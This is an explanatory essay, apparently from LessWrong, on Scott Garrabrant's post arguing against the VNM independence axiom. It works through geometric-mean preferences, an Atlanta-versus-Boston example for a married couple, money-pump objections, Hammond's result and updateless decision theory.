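# Scott Garrabrant's Case Against the Independence Axiom in "Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational"

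## The independence axiom and Garrabrant's definition of geometric rationality

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. The standard answer is expected utility theory, in which the agent assigns each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern ("VNM") proved that an agent whose preferences obey a few simple axioms behaves as though it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Theorists who want a different rule therefore have to give up at least one axiom, and most drop or weaken independence.

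The mathematician Scott Garrabrant also argued against the independence axiom in "Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational", a short post on the discussion forum LessWrong dated 27 November 2022. His agents rank gambles by a geometric mean over several utility functions. As a result, they sometimes prefer a coin flip to either of its two possible outcomes, which the independence axiom rules out.

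### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery, in this literature, is any option that could end in different outcomes with known probabilities. A roulette bet is one, and so is an operation that has worked for 99 percent of similar patients, to take a case from Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. A certain outcome counts as a lottery too, with a probability of 1 on a single prize, and a lottery can have other lotteries as its prizes. If lottery L gives outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, and u is the agent's utility function, then the expected utility of L is

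EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses an example with three holidays to show how utilities can be derived from preferences. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok gets 3/4. The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, and values of 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff would represent her preferences equally well. In expected utility theory, multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant never changes the preferences it represents. In Garrabrant's theory, multiplying still leaves them unchanged, but adding a constant can change them.

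Write A ⪯ B when the agent likes B at least as much as A. The axioms in their usual modern form are these:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, A ⪯ B or B ⪯ A (or both, in which case the agent is indifferent).
- Transitivity: if A ⪯ B and B ⪯ C, then A ⪯ C.
- Continuity: if B lies strictly between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: for any lotteries A, B and C and any probability p below 1, A ⪯ B if and only if pC + (1−p)A ⪯ pC + (1−p)B.

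Stefánsson lists a fifth axiom, under which two lotteries with the same final probabilities are equally good, however many stages they have. Most presentations build this into the definition of a lottery.

Few people object to transitivity. Completeness is more contentious. Stefánsson quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, since an agent may have no opinion about lotteries it will never face. Continuity bothers people who think that no chance of death is worth running for £10, although they would accept the small risk of crossing a street to pick up a £10 note. Garrabrant objects to independence and does not challenge the other three axioms.

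Independence is the rule that only the differences between two lotteries should affect a choice between them. Suppose the holidaymaker prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, and a travel company tells her that there is a one in five chance it will send her to Cardiff whatever she chooses. Otherwise, it will send her to the city she chooses now. She should still choose Bangkok, because the chance of Cardiff is the same either way.

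Mathematically, independence makes preferences linear in the probabilities. For an expected utility maximizer the linearity is easy to see, since

EU(pC + (1−p)A) = p·EU(C) + (1−p)·EU(A).

The expected utility of the mixture with B has the same form, and subtracting the expression for A from the one for B cancels the terms in C. This leaves (1−p) times the difference between EU(B) and EU(A), so mixing shrinks the difference without reversing it. Conversely, as Stefánsson notes, a preference ordering has to satisfy some version of independence to be representable as a probability-weighted sum of the values of outcomes.

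The consequence of independence that matters most for Garrabrant's post is that a mixture of two lotteries is never better than the better of the two. If A ⪯ B, then applying the axiom with B in place of C gives pB + (1−p)A ⪯ pB + (1−p)B, and the right-hand side is B. An agent with VNM preferences may therefore be indifferent among A, B and a coin flip between them, but it cannot strictly prefer the flip to both.

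### The definition

The post is the seventh of eight in a sequence that began on 21 November 2022. Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, uses the sequence's title to name a cluster of techniques that tend to maximize a geometric mean of some natural quantity. He includes Nash bargaining (a way of dividing the gains from an agreement), Kelly betting (a rule for how much to stake), Thompson sampling (taking each action with the probability that it is the best one) and, arguably, Bayesian updating. Some of these techniques involve randomizing, which conflicts with the VNM axioms, as Garrabrant decided to acknowledge openly in the seventh post.

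For that, Garrabrant needed something more exact than a cluster of techniques. He wrote a definition for that post only, adding that he did not think it was good enough in general. When a reader praised the sequence's theoretical grounding, he replied that he did not think it had much. He said he had been holding the posts back to develop some, but then published what he had.

The definition is as follows. An agent is geometrically rational if there is a probability distribution P over utility functions, each with values in a fixed interval, such that for all lotteries L and M

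L ⪯ M if and only if G(U∼P) E(O∼L) U(O) ≤ G(U∼P) E(O∼M) U(O).

Each side works from the inside out. U(O) is the value of one utility function U at one outcome O. E(O∼L) is the ordinary expected value, over the outcomes that lottery L might produce. That leaves one number for each utility function. G(U∼P) is the geometric mean of those numbers, weighted by P. With finitely many functions U₁ to Uₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ that sum to 1, and Eᵢ(L) for the expected value of Uᵢ under L, the score of a lottery is

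E₁(L)^w₁ × E₂(L)^w₂ × … × Eₙ(L)^wₙ,

and with two equally weighted functions it is the square root of the product of the two expected values.

Suppose L gives expected values of 0.9 and 0.4, while M gives 0.62 and 0.62. By the ordinary mean, L wins, 0.65 to 0.62. By the geometric mean, L scores √0.36 = 0.6, so M wins. Unequal numbers always have a lower geometric mean than ordinary mean, and a single expected value of 0 makes the geometric mean 0 however high the others are. The result also depends on the weights. If the function that has 0.9 under L gets a weight of 3/4, L's score rises to about 0.73 and L beats M.

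If P puts all its weight on one utility function, the geometric mean is just that function's expected utility, so the agent maximizes expected utility. VNM rationality is therefore a special case of geometric rationality, at least for agents whose utility functions are bounded and so fit inside an interval. Geometrically rational agents in general still have complete and transitive preferences, because they rank lotteries by a numerical score. With finitely many utility functions, the score also changes continuously with the probabilities, so the continuity axiom holds too and independence is the only axiom that can fail.

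Independence fails in a small example with one prize and two utility functions, each with weight 1/2. In outcome X, U₁ is 1 and U₂ is 0. In outcome Y, the prize goes the other way and the values are reversed. X scores √(1×0) = 0 and Y also scores 0, so the agent is indifferent between them. Independence requires the agent to remain indifferent when each outcome is mixed half-and-half with X. Mixing X with X gives X again, with a score of 0. Mixing Y with X gives a fair coin flip, under which both functions have an expected value of 1/2 and the score is √(1/2 × 1/2) = 0.5. The agent therefore strictly prefers the coin flip to both X and Y. If X has probability q, the score is √(q(1−q)), which is highest at q = 1/2. This calculation doesn't settle whether anyone ought to want the coin flip.

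### Why the order of the averages matters

The violation depends on taking expected values first and the geometric mean second. If the agent reverses the order, it combines the utility functions at each outcome before applying probabilities. The geometric mean of 1 and 0 is 0 at both X and Y, so a coin flip between them has an expected value of 0. The agent is VNM rational in this case because it combines U₁ and U₂ into a single function and ranks lotteries by that function's expected value.

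| How the agent averages | X | Y | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean of the expected values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected value of the geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric mean over outcomes, then over functions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric mean of the expected values (Garrabrant) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the LessWrong post *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations*, StrivingForLegibility (2024) proved that an agent maximizing the geometric mean of a positive quantity V over outcomes is VNM rational. That mean equals e raised to the expected value of ln V, and the exponential function is increasing, so the agent makes the same choices as one maximizing the expected value of ln V. Since ln V is an ordinary utility function, those choices are VNM rational. The same argument covers the harmonic mean and any other mean that works by applying an increasing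 function, averaging, and then undoing the function. StrivingForLegibility takes this to mean that no procedure using only one of these averages throughout can capture a group that would rather flip a coin, for fairness, than give any one member its favorite outcome. Capturing such a group takes two different kinds of average, and the best model the author knew of was Garrabrant's geometric mean of expected utilities.

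The logarithm of Garrabrant's score, w₁·ln E₁(L) + w₂·ln E₂(L), shows why. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, but here the probabilities are inside logarithms, which makes the score concave in them and so favors mixtures.

Garrabrant lists Kelly betting among the geometric techniques, but a Kelly bettor can still satisfy the VNM axioms. Suppose a gambler has $100 and a 60 percent chance of winning an even-money bet. Under Kelly's rule, she should stake $20, which gives the highest expected logarithm of her wealth and, equivalently, the highest geometric mean, about $102. Staking everything would give an ordinary expected value of $120 but a geometric mean of zero. When a reader asked how the definition was supposed to cover Kelly bettors, Garrabrant answered that he had Nash bargaining more centrally in mind, and that a Kelly bettor, who maximizes a utility function logarithmic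 in wealth, "can be seen as VNM rational". She takes the geometric mean over outcomes and has only one utility function. Her preferences violate the continuity axiom if total ruin is among the outcomes, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but the axioms hold as long as she always keeps some money.

### The zero point and Nash bargaining

Garrabrant's definition uses a utility function with values in a fixed interval, but he does not give the interval's endpoints. A geometric mean needs numbers that are not negative, so 0 to 1 is the natural choice. He calls such a function "interval valued", a term the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses differently, for a utility function whose differences are meaningful.

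Apart from the problem of negative numbers, a geometrically rational agent's preferences depend on where each utility function has its zero. Requiring values between 0 and 1 does not settle this, so the zero has to be specified along with the functions in P. In the single-prize example, suppose we replace U₁ with a function that is 1 at X and 1/2 at Y. This function is U₁ plus a constant, halved, so on its own it represents the same preferences as U₁, and its values still lie between 0 and 1. But X and Y are no longer tied. X now scores 0, the coin flip about 0.61, and Y about 0.71, and no mixture of X and Y is as good as Y for certain. If we instead halve the original U₁ without shifting it, every lottery's score falls by the same factor and the ranking stays the same.

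Nash bargaining includes this information. In John Nash's 1950 version, two parties can agree on any of a set of options, including random mixtures of them, and each party's zero is what it gets if they fail to agree. The solution is the option with the highest product of the two parties' gains over their zeros. If the parties have different weights, used as exponents on their gains, the product becomes the score in Garrabrant's definition. Garrabrant extends the formula from picking a single option to ranking all lotteries.

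The product is attractive because it doesn't require a common scale for different people's utilities. Two people can agree on every lottery over the three holidays even if one would love Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least, so their preferences don't reveal this difference. In *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, the opening post of the sequence, Garrabrant (2022) saw some hope of fixing a zero for each person, perhaps as a default world that is achievable for everyone at once, but wrote that he had no proposal for fixing the scales.

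He then showed that, given the zeros and the weights, one can choose the scales so that two rival principles agree. In his usage, a utilitarian maximizes the weighted average of everyone's expected utility, and an egalitarian maximizes the expected utility of whoever has least. The principles agree when the scales give everyone exactly 1 from the Nash solution. If some other option had an average above 1, a small step toward it would also raise the average logarithm, which the Nash solution already maximizes. So the utilitarian cannot improve on the Nash solution. The egalitarian cannot either, because raising everyone above 1 would also raise the average above 1. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* proves that the solution nevertheless puts more emphasis on the utilitarian side.

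The egalitarian side is still enough to violate independence. Garrabrant points out that egalitarians sometimes randomize between outcomes for fairness, which utilitarians have no need to do. His main argument against the axiom relies on this kind of fairness within a married couple, which he treats as a single agent.

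## A couple choosing between Atlanta and Boston

Alice and Bob are married and want to buy a house in the city where they will spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only two options, the couple would move to Boston.

Then Bob hears of a job in California that would let him try to save the world. The couple thinks he has an 80 percent chance of getting an offer next week. For Bob, California would be much better than either other city. For Alice, it would be about as good as Boston. If the offer comes, they will clearly take it. But they need a policy, a plan made in advance for each possible outcome, so they must also decide where to go if it doesn't. In Garrabrant's story, they choose Atlanta. Bob does very well in the 80 percent of cases that end in California, so they think it fair to give Alice her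 preferred city in the rest.

The couple's preferences violate the independence axiom. The two policies are "California if possible, otherwise Atlanta" and "California if possible, otherwise Boston", and each has the same 80 percent chance of California. Since the couple prefers Boston to Atlanta, the axiom requires it to prefer the Boston policy, but it prefers the Atlanta policy. Garrabrant does not think the couple is making a mistake.

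### Putting numbers on the example

Garrabrant gives no utilities, so the ones below are illustrative and fit his description. The two spouses have equal weights, so the geometric mean of their utilities is the square root of the product. Taking the square root doesn't change which product is larger, so comparing products gives the same ranking as comparing geometric means.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
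|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Sum | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Without the California option, Boston has the higher product of utilities, 0.20 to Atlanta's 0.12. Under "California, otherwise Atlanta", Alice's expected utility is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44 and Bob's is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, for a product of 0.3696. Under "California, otherwise Boston", Alice has 0.40 and Bob 0.90, for a product of 0.36, so Atlanta is now the better fallback.

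The order changes because the product of their utilities depends on proportional gains and losses. Without California, choosing Boston over Atlanta multiplies Bob's utility by 2.5 and lowers Alice's by a third. With an 80 percent chance of California, the same switch raises Bob's expected utility by only about 7 percent, because most of it comes from California, and lowers Alice's by about 9 percent.

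If p is the chance of California, the Atlanta policy's score minus the Boston policy's score is 0.08 × (1 − p) × (2p − 1), which is positive whenever p is between one half and 1.

| Chance of California | Otherwise Atlanta | Otherwise Boston |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 30 percent | 0.2376 | 0.26 |
| 50 percent | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 80 percent | 0.3696 | 0.36 |

At exactly one half, the two policies tie. The couple would rather toss a fair coin to settle the fallback, which gives Alice 0.45 and Bob 0.675, for a score of about 0.304.

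If the couple added their utilities, they would choose Boston both times, by 0.9 to 0.8 in the plain choice and by 1.30 to 1.28 with an 80 percent chance of California. They would then be VNM rational, so a chance of California could narrow the gap but not reverse the choice. Each spouse's preferences are the same in both cases, so the violation comes entirely from how Garrabrant's couple combines their utilities.

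### Putting the failed offer into the outcome

One reader objected in the comments that the example does not count against independence, because its outcomes leave out a fact that matters to the couple. Living in Atlanta after a job offer fell through is a different outcome from living in Atlanta when there was never any job. If the couple may value these differently, a single utility function fits their choices again. The reader proposed using, in effect, Bob's utilities if the offer comes and Alice's if it does not. He found this cleaner than a theory in which an agent's preferences shift with its own probabilities, since agents care about events in the world.

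The proposal works for the one case that Garrabrant describes, but it fails when the probability changes. The couple prefers Boston as its fallback at a 30 percent chance of California, by 0.26 to 0.2376, but prefers Atlanta at 80 percent. In both cases the couple moves to the fallback city only after the offer has fallen through, so if the outcomes were labeled with just this fact, Atlanta would have to be both worse and better than Boston.

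The label must therefore also include how likely the offer was. With that added, a single function exists for these numbers. It gives California 0.40, Boston 0.20, and Atlanta 0.12 + 0.16p, where p is the chance Bob had of getting the California offer he did not get. Its expected value equals the couple's score for both policies at every p. Atlanta's value rises with p and exceeds Boston's when p is above one half.

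Including the probability in the label is still not enough in general. If California had been no better than Boston for Bob, the couple would have kept Boston as the fallback at 80 percent too, with a score of 0.20 against 0.1936. So the label has to include the whole lottery, both what fell through and its probability. Finding the values of the labeled outcomes then requires calculating the geometric scores first.

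Decision theorists have argued about whether this sort of relabeling saves the axiom or leaves it without content, mostly in discussing the Allais paradox, which involves a pair of choices. *On The Independence Axiom* (Ihor 2026) uses a version in which the first choice is between one million euros for certain and a gamble with an 89 percent chance of one million, a 10 percent chance of five million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 percent chance of one million and a 10 percent chance of five million. Most people take the certain million in the first and the five-million gamble in the second. Independence forbids this combination, because the second choice is the first with an 89 percent chance of one million removed from both options. Ihor thinks that people who choose this way are rational and that the axiom should be rejected.

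In the comments on that post, the philosopher Elliott Thornley defended the axiom. He wrote that the Allais preferences can be rational if you would feel extra disappointed at getting nothing when there was only a 1 percent chance of it. But he argued that getting nothing and feeling extra disappointed is a different outcome from just getting nothing, so the preferences do not violate independence. Ihor replied that this defense makes the axiom unfalsifiable. Some feeling or circumstance can always explain a choice, so no pattern of behavior would count as a violation, and no one could use the axiom to show that someone's preferences are irrational. He added that he was criticizing the axiom as people apply it in practice, to outcomes such as money, consumption or years of life.

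Thornley's point fits Allais better than it fits the couple. If the offer falls through, Bob is the disappointed spouse, and consoling him would mean moving to Boston. Another reader of Garrabrant's post pointed to Alice's feelings instead, suggesting that once the couple has made its plan, the real choice is between Boston with an upset Alice and Atlanta without one. That may explain why Bob sticks to the plan, but the couple already prefers the Atlanta policy while drawing up the plan, before Bob has promised anything. The outcome has to include the fairness of the arrangement itself, which depends on the odds.

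Wolfgang Schwarz defends doing this in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. He argues that an outcome should specify everything the agent cares about, and that people care about fairness and risk as well as goods and feelings. He accepts that no behavior, taken alone, can then conflict with expected utility theory, but he thinks this is no worse than the situation of many respectable scientific theories, which scientists can test only together with background assumptions. For example, we can safely assume that players at a world chess championship want to win, and then check whether their moves serve that aim.

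Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, are much less satisfied, because they find that relabelings tend to be logically trivial, incomplete, and cut off from the rest of decision theory. They propose developing each relabeling into a proper theory and checking whether it still reconciles the axiom with the choices that seem to violate it. For the Allais paradox, they tried existing theories of regret and disappointment, and found that the result either preserves the axiom or reproduces the Allais choices, but never both. This counts against Thornley's defense, at least once someone tries to make it precise. They conclude that one eventually has to defend either the axiom or the preferences that conflict with it.

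In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, Schwarz replies that the disagreement is largely verbal. Economists want to predict what consumers will buy, so they define utility over material goods, whereas philosophers want a general account of how to pursue any goal. He also discusses a compromise from the philosopher John Broome, who would treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Schwarz rejects this limit because someone with an irrational desire can still act correctly given that desire. For Alice and Bob, the result of applying Broome's rule depends on whether it is rational to care about a move to California that did not happen. Garrabrant thinks it is and his critics mostly think it is not, so the rule does not settle their disagreement.

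*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also raises a problem for relabeling that applies even if one shares Schwarz's general view. The VNM theorem assumes that any outcomes can be prizes in a lottery with any probabilities. Take the outcome "Atlanta, after an 80 percent chance of California fell through". No lottery can deliver it for certain, since a lottery that was certain to end in Atlanta never had an 80 percent chance of ending in California. The couple can hardly have a preference about something logically impossible, yet the completeness axiom requires one. Schwarz calls this "a genuine cost", because it takes away a popular way of defining utility and a popular argument for maximizing it. Relabeling therefore stops the couple from violating independence, but it also prevents them from meeting the assumptions of the theorem that made independence important.

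### Compensating Alice

Another objection from the comments is that the couple's plan is wasteful. If the offer fails, they could move to Boston after all and Bob could compensate Alice, leaving both better off than in Atlanta.

The illustrative numbers support this if Bob can transfer utility to Alice one for one. In Boston he has 0.5 and she has 0.4. If he gives her 0.25, she ends up with 0.65 and he with 0.25, so both do better than in Atlanta, where she has 0.6 and he has 0.2. Before the offer is decided, Alice's expected utility with this deal is 0.45 and Bob's is 0.85. Their product is 0.3825, higher than the 0.3696 of the Atlanta policy, so a geometrically rational couple would prefer the deal.

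Garrabrant agreed that if the spouses can transfer utility freely at some exchange rate, they should maximize the sum of their utilities at that rate and use a side payment to compensate. But he assumed that they can't compensate each other efficiently, and he chose a big decision so that such compensation would not obviously be available.

The example depends heavily on this assumption. If the offer fails, Alice needs 0.2 to be as well off in Boston as in Atlanta, and Bob can spare up to 0.3. So the couple sticks with Atlanta only if each unit Bob gives up brings Alice no more than two-thirds of a unit. Married people can compensate each other in many ways. Alice could choose the house, for example, or they could spend every summer in Atlanta. Whether such concessions are enough will vary from couple to couple, and Garrabrant can fairly stipulate a couple for whom they aren't.

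Still, the stipulation limits what the example can show. A third reader suggested giving more resources to whichever spouse has had the worse luck, expecting this to restore independence. In this example it does, if transfers between the spouses are free and one-for-one. The product is then highest when the spouses split the total equally, so the couple ranks policies by their totals and picks Boston whatever the chance of California. Garrabrant's couple breaks the axiom because it has no better way to share than adjusting the chances of ending up in each city.

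### From couples to individuals

Garrabrant says he chose a married couple because it makes the desire for fairness easier to understand. He also thinks it makes sense for individuals to treat their own different types of preferences this way. The post ends there, without an example of such a person or an argument for the claim.

Suppose Alice's numbers measure how well each city suits one woman's wish to live near her family, and Bob's measure how well it suits her ambition. She would choose Boston if California had never come up, and Atlanta if an 80 percent chance of California had just fallen through. To justify this, she would have to say that her ambition had already had its share because it had a good chance of California, even though that chance came to nothing. That argument makes sense between spouses, since Alice is a separate person who would otherwise lose out whatever happened.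 It is much less clear that one woman's wish to live near her family can have a complaint against her own ambition. Compensation is also easier to arrange within one life, because she already divides her time and money among everything she cares about.

*Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a retelling of the sequence written about three years later, calls the couple's choice wisdom but leaves open how much it depends on the institution they have built around their partnership. It also gives considerations on both sides for single minds. The parts of a mind normally survive or die together, which forces them to share and may make it harmless for one to exploit another. But some parts may value certain things above survival, and those parts might not accept the arrangement.

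Elsewhere in the sequence, Garrabrant allows ordinary averaging inside smaller units where fairness is not needed, and warns that if the units are too small, an agent could end up never maximizing anything. So even on his view, some of a person's preferences should just be added together. He does not say which ones, or how a person could tell them apart from those that deserve a fair share.

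## The offer to switch cities for a penny

The usual objection to violating independence is that a trader could take the agent's money and give it nothing in return. Decision theorists call this a money pump, and Garrabrant calls it a Dutch book. In his example, a trader offers Alice and Bob a choice between "California if possible, otherwise Atlanta" and "California if possible, otherwise Boston", and they choose the Atlanta policy. Then they learn that Bob did not get the job, and the trader offers to switch them to Boston for a penny. The couple prefers Boston when Atlanta and Boston are the only options, so it seems they should pay, although they could have had the Boston policy for free.

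Garrabrant answers that they would turn the offer down for the sake of fairness, which also led them to the Atlanta policy. Defenders of independence doubt that a rational agent can still cite fairness once California is no longer an option.

### Three ways to deal with the trader

This example uses the illustrative utilities from the last section and a fee that lowers each spouse's utility by 0.001. A couple that looks only at its remaining options pays the fee, because the product of their utilities is about 0.199 in Boston after the fee and 0.12 in Atlanta. Before anyone knows whether the offer will come, this behavior gives Alice an expected utility of 0.3998 and Bob 0.8998, for a score of about 0.3597. Both free policies score higher, Boston at 0.36 and Atlanta at 0.3696. If the couple had started with the Boston policy, the trader could have collected twice, first for changing the fallback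 to Atlanta and then for changing it back.

In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson call this kind of agent myopic because it does whatever looks best at each moment. They contrast it with a sophisticated agent, which predicts its own later choices and treats them as fixed when it decides what to do now, and a resolute agent, which chooses the best overall plan at the start and keeps to it.

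A sophisticated couple knows that it would move to Boston if the offer failed, so it doesn't regard "otherwise Atlanta" as a real option and settles for the Boston policy at the start. It pays the trader nothing, but it ends up with 0.36 even though a policy it ranks higher was available.

A cleverer trader can make this couple pay too. The philosopher Gustafsson (2022) describes the scheme in *Money-Pump Arguments* and credits it to the economist Peter Hammond, among others. The couple starts with the Atlanta policy. Before the job offer is decided, the trader proposes to lock that policy in for a fee, owed whatever happens. If they decline and the job falls through, he will let them swap Atlanta for Boston at no charge. The couple knows in advance that if they decline, they will swap if the job falls through, so declining is worth 0.36. Locking in Atlanta for 0.001 each is worth 0.439 ×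 0.839, or about 0.3683, so they pay. Yet they could have kept the Atlanta policy for free, at 0.3696, by turning down both of the trader's offers. The trader could charge each spouse up to about 0.0075.

This version is the more serious problem for Garrabrant. As Gustafsson points out, losing money to someone who knows more than you is not necessarily a sign of irrationality, and a myopic couple could say that it never expected the trader to come back. The sophisticated couple can't say that, because it has full information and still loses money, whether or not Bob gets the job.

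A resolute couple turns down both traders, moves to Atlanta if the offer fails, and gets the full 0.3696.

| The couple | With the first trader | With the trader who sells a lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Re-evaluates at each step | Pays for Boston: 0.3597 | Depends on what it expects to do later |
| Foresees its own choices | Picks Boston at the start: 0.36 | Pays to lock in Atlanta: 0.3683 |
| Keeps to its plan | Moves to Atlanta: 0.3696 | Declines everything: 0.3696 |

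The couple in Garrabrant's post behaves like the one in the last row. Its preferences also need this defense more than some other violations of independence do. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) covers several versions of the axiom. The weakest forbids only outright reversals, where someone prefers one lottery to another but has the opposite preference once both are mixed with a third. Alice and Bob's preference is an outright reversal, and the argument for the version that forbids it needs very few assumptions. The arguments for stronger versions, which also forbid making or breaking ties, need more.

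### Hammond's result

Hammond showed in 1988 why only the resolute couple escapes. As *On The Independence Axiom* presents his result, two principles about decisions made in stages together imply independence. One is dynamic consistency, which means carrying out at each later choice the plan judged best at the start. The other is consequentialism about choice points, the rule that a choice may depend only on what is still possible. (It has nothing to do with consequentialism in ethics.)

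Alice and Bob's case shows how the proof works. Once the job has fallen through, they face a choice between Atlanta and Boston. If only what is still possible matters, this choice is the same as if there had never been a job, so they must choose Boston. If they are also dynamically consistent, they now do what they judged best at the start, so they must have ranked the Boston policy above the Atlanta policy. The same reasoning applies to any two lotteries and any third lottery mixed into both, which gives the independence axiom.

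Bradley and Stefánsson make explicit a further assumption, which they call reduction. It requires the agent to rank a plan as it would rank a one-step lottery with the same outcomes and probabilities. Some theorists reject reduction, but Garrabrant can't, because his definition scores a policy as a lottery. He therefore has to give up one of the other two principles. He keeps dynamic consistency and drops consequentialism about choice points.

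Hammond's result allows this. It shows that the two principles together imply independence, and an agent that keeps only dynamic consistency never pays to abandon its plan. *On The Independence Axiom* uses this to argue that one can violate the axiom safely. Its author, Ihor, at first wrote that sophisticated choosers were safe too. Elliott Thornley objected that they can pay for something they could have had for free, and Ihor added a note agreeing that only resolute choosers avoid this.

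### Garrabrant's argument about updating

Garrabrant gave a more general argument in December 2022, about a month after his post, in a comment on someone else's LessWrong post, *why the focus on expected utility maximisers*. He wrote that expected utility maximization is a mistake and pointed to the sentence in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* where he thought the mistake happens. The essay uses a version of the Allais paradox to defend the independence axiom.

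In Yudkowsky's version, most people prefer $1 million for sure to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. Each option in the second pair amounts to a 50 percent chance of the matching option in the first. Yudkowsky then imagines a switch that can be set to A, the sure million, or B, the gamble, and a coin that he will flip in one minute. If the coin lands heads, you get nothing, and if it lands tails, you play the option the switch is set to.

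In Yudkowsky's example, the switch starts at A. Before the coin flip, you prefer B, so you pay a penny to change it. When the coin lands tails, you prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, so you pay another penny to return the switch to A, where it was before you spent the two cents.

Garrabrant objects that learning the coin landed tails doesn't mean you should stop caring about the world where it landed heads. If you keep choosing by a policy that covers both worlds, you leave the switch at B and keep your second penny. He says every argument for utility that he knows of assumes or implies that once you observe something, you stop caring about the worlds where you would have observed something else. He calls agents that keep caring about those worlds updateless.

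Garrabrant thought good agents are updateless because other decision problems seem to require it. One is counterfactual mugging, in which someone who can reliably predict your behavior flips a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $50. If it lands heads, she gives you $1 million, but only if she predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the flip, you would want to be a person who pays. But an agent that cares only about the worlds still possible keeps its $50 after seeing tails, so it doesn't get the million on heads. Such an agent would change how it decides if it could do so before the flip. Garrabrant wants agents to be reflectively stable, which roughly means they don't want to rewrite themselves like this, and he thinks reflectively stable agents are updateless.

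Garrabrant's complaint is partly that theorists are inconsistent. Many people on LessWrong reject the inference from "this branch did not happen" to "this branch no longer matters" when they discuss counterfactual mugging, but accept it when it supports the independence axiom. He told one reader that anyone who finds the usual style of argument for independence convincing should probably also be convinced by arguments that would make them update and lose reflective stability.

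Garrabrant said in the replies that rational agents can have a utility function but don't have to, which is a narrower conclusion than the claim that utility is a mistake might suggest. He also said that nobody, himself included, really understands decision theory or has a coherent proposal. By "updateless" he meant only that an agent doesn't update and forget the other worlds.

### Updateless agents that obey the axiom

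An updateless agent can also satisfy independence. In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009, an agent chooses a policy for all the observations it might make, without first updating on the ones it has made. In the theory's usual form, the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility. Suppose it cares only about expected money. In the counterfactual mugging, the policy of paying is worth half of $1 million minus half of $50, which is $499,975, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. The agent therefore pays while still maximizing expected utility.

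Paying in the counterfactual mugging doesn't violate the independence axiom, though one reader of Garrabrant's comment thought it did, because you prefer keeping $50 to losing it and yet prefer the policy in which you lose it on tails. Independence doesn't apply here because the two policies share no third lottery. They also differ on heads, where only someone who would pay on tails gets the million. Independence does apply to Alice and Bob, because both of their policies lead to California with the same probability and on the same terms. Someone can therefore be willing to pay in the counterfactual mugging without being committed to choosing as the couple does.

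In the 2026 debate under *On The Independence Axiom*, Ihor treated updatelessness and violations of independence as nearly the same thing. A commenter objected that an updateless agent may seem to violate the axiom in its individual actions, but obeys it when choosing among policies. But Dai said in the same discussion that the theory came partly from his 2009 observation that independence fails for uncertainty about one's own place in the world, such as which of several copies one is. He kept expected utility for uncertainty about mathematical facts only as "a temporary placeholder", and as far as he knew, nobody had yet replaced it.

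Benja Fallenstein's *Why you must maximize expected utility* (2012), written to prepare for a series on updateless reasoning, goes further and defends independence for an agent that chooses whole plans. *On The Independence Axiom* retells the argument with an ideal adviser who surveys every complete plan and picks the best. If you would like a plan better than its alternative after one experimental result, and no less after the other, you should already prefer it. The couple would find the Boston policy better if the offer never comes and equally good if it does, so by this argument they should prefer it now.

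Garrabrant can deny that the Boston policy looks better to the couple when the offer fails, since it looks better only if the couple has stopped counting the California worlds. But he then needs a reason to count those worlds in a way that makes Atlanta better, and updatelessness doesn't give him one. In the replies to his comment, he suggested giving an updateless agent any complete ranking of lotteries, whether or not the ranking satisfies independence, and letting it choose the policy whose lottery it ranks highest. This works, but equally well for a couple that adds its utilities and always picks Boston. The case for Atlanta rests on fairness between the spouses, and updatelessness only protects the couple from the trader once they prefer Atlanta.

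### Acting against a present preference

Gustafsson thinks that resolute choice stops looking plausible once someone explains how it works, and he rejects all six versions he distinguishes. In his comments on *On The Independence Axiom*, Thornley reduced the main objection to a dilemma. If the resolute agent prefers to abandon the plan when the time comes to carry it out, sticking to the plan means acting against its own preference, which seems irrational. If it doesn't, its preferences have changed, and it is strange to defend preferences by giving them up to avoid losing money.

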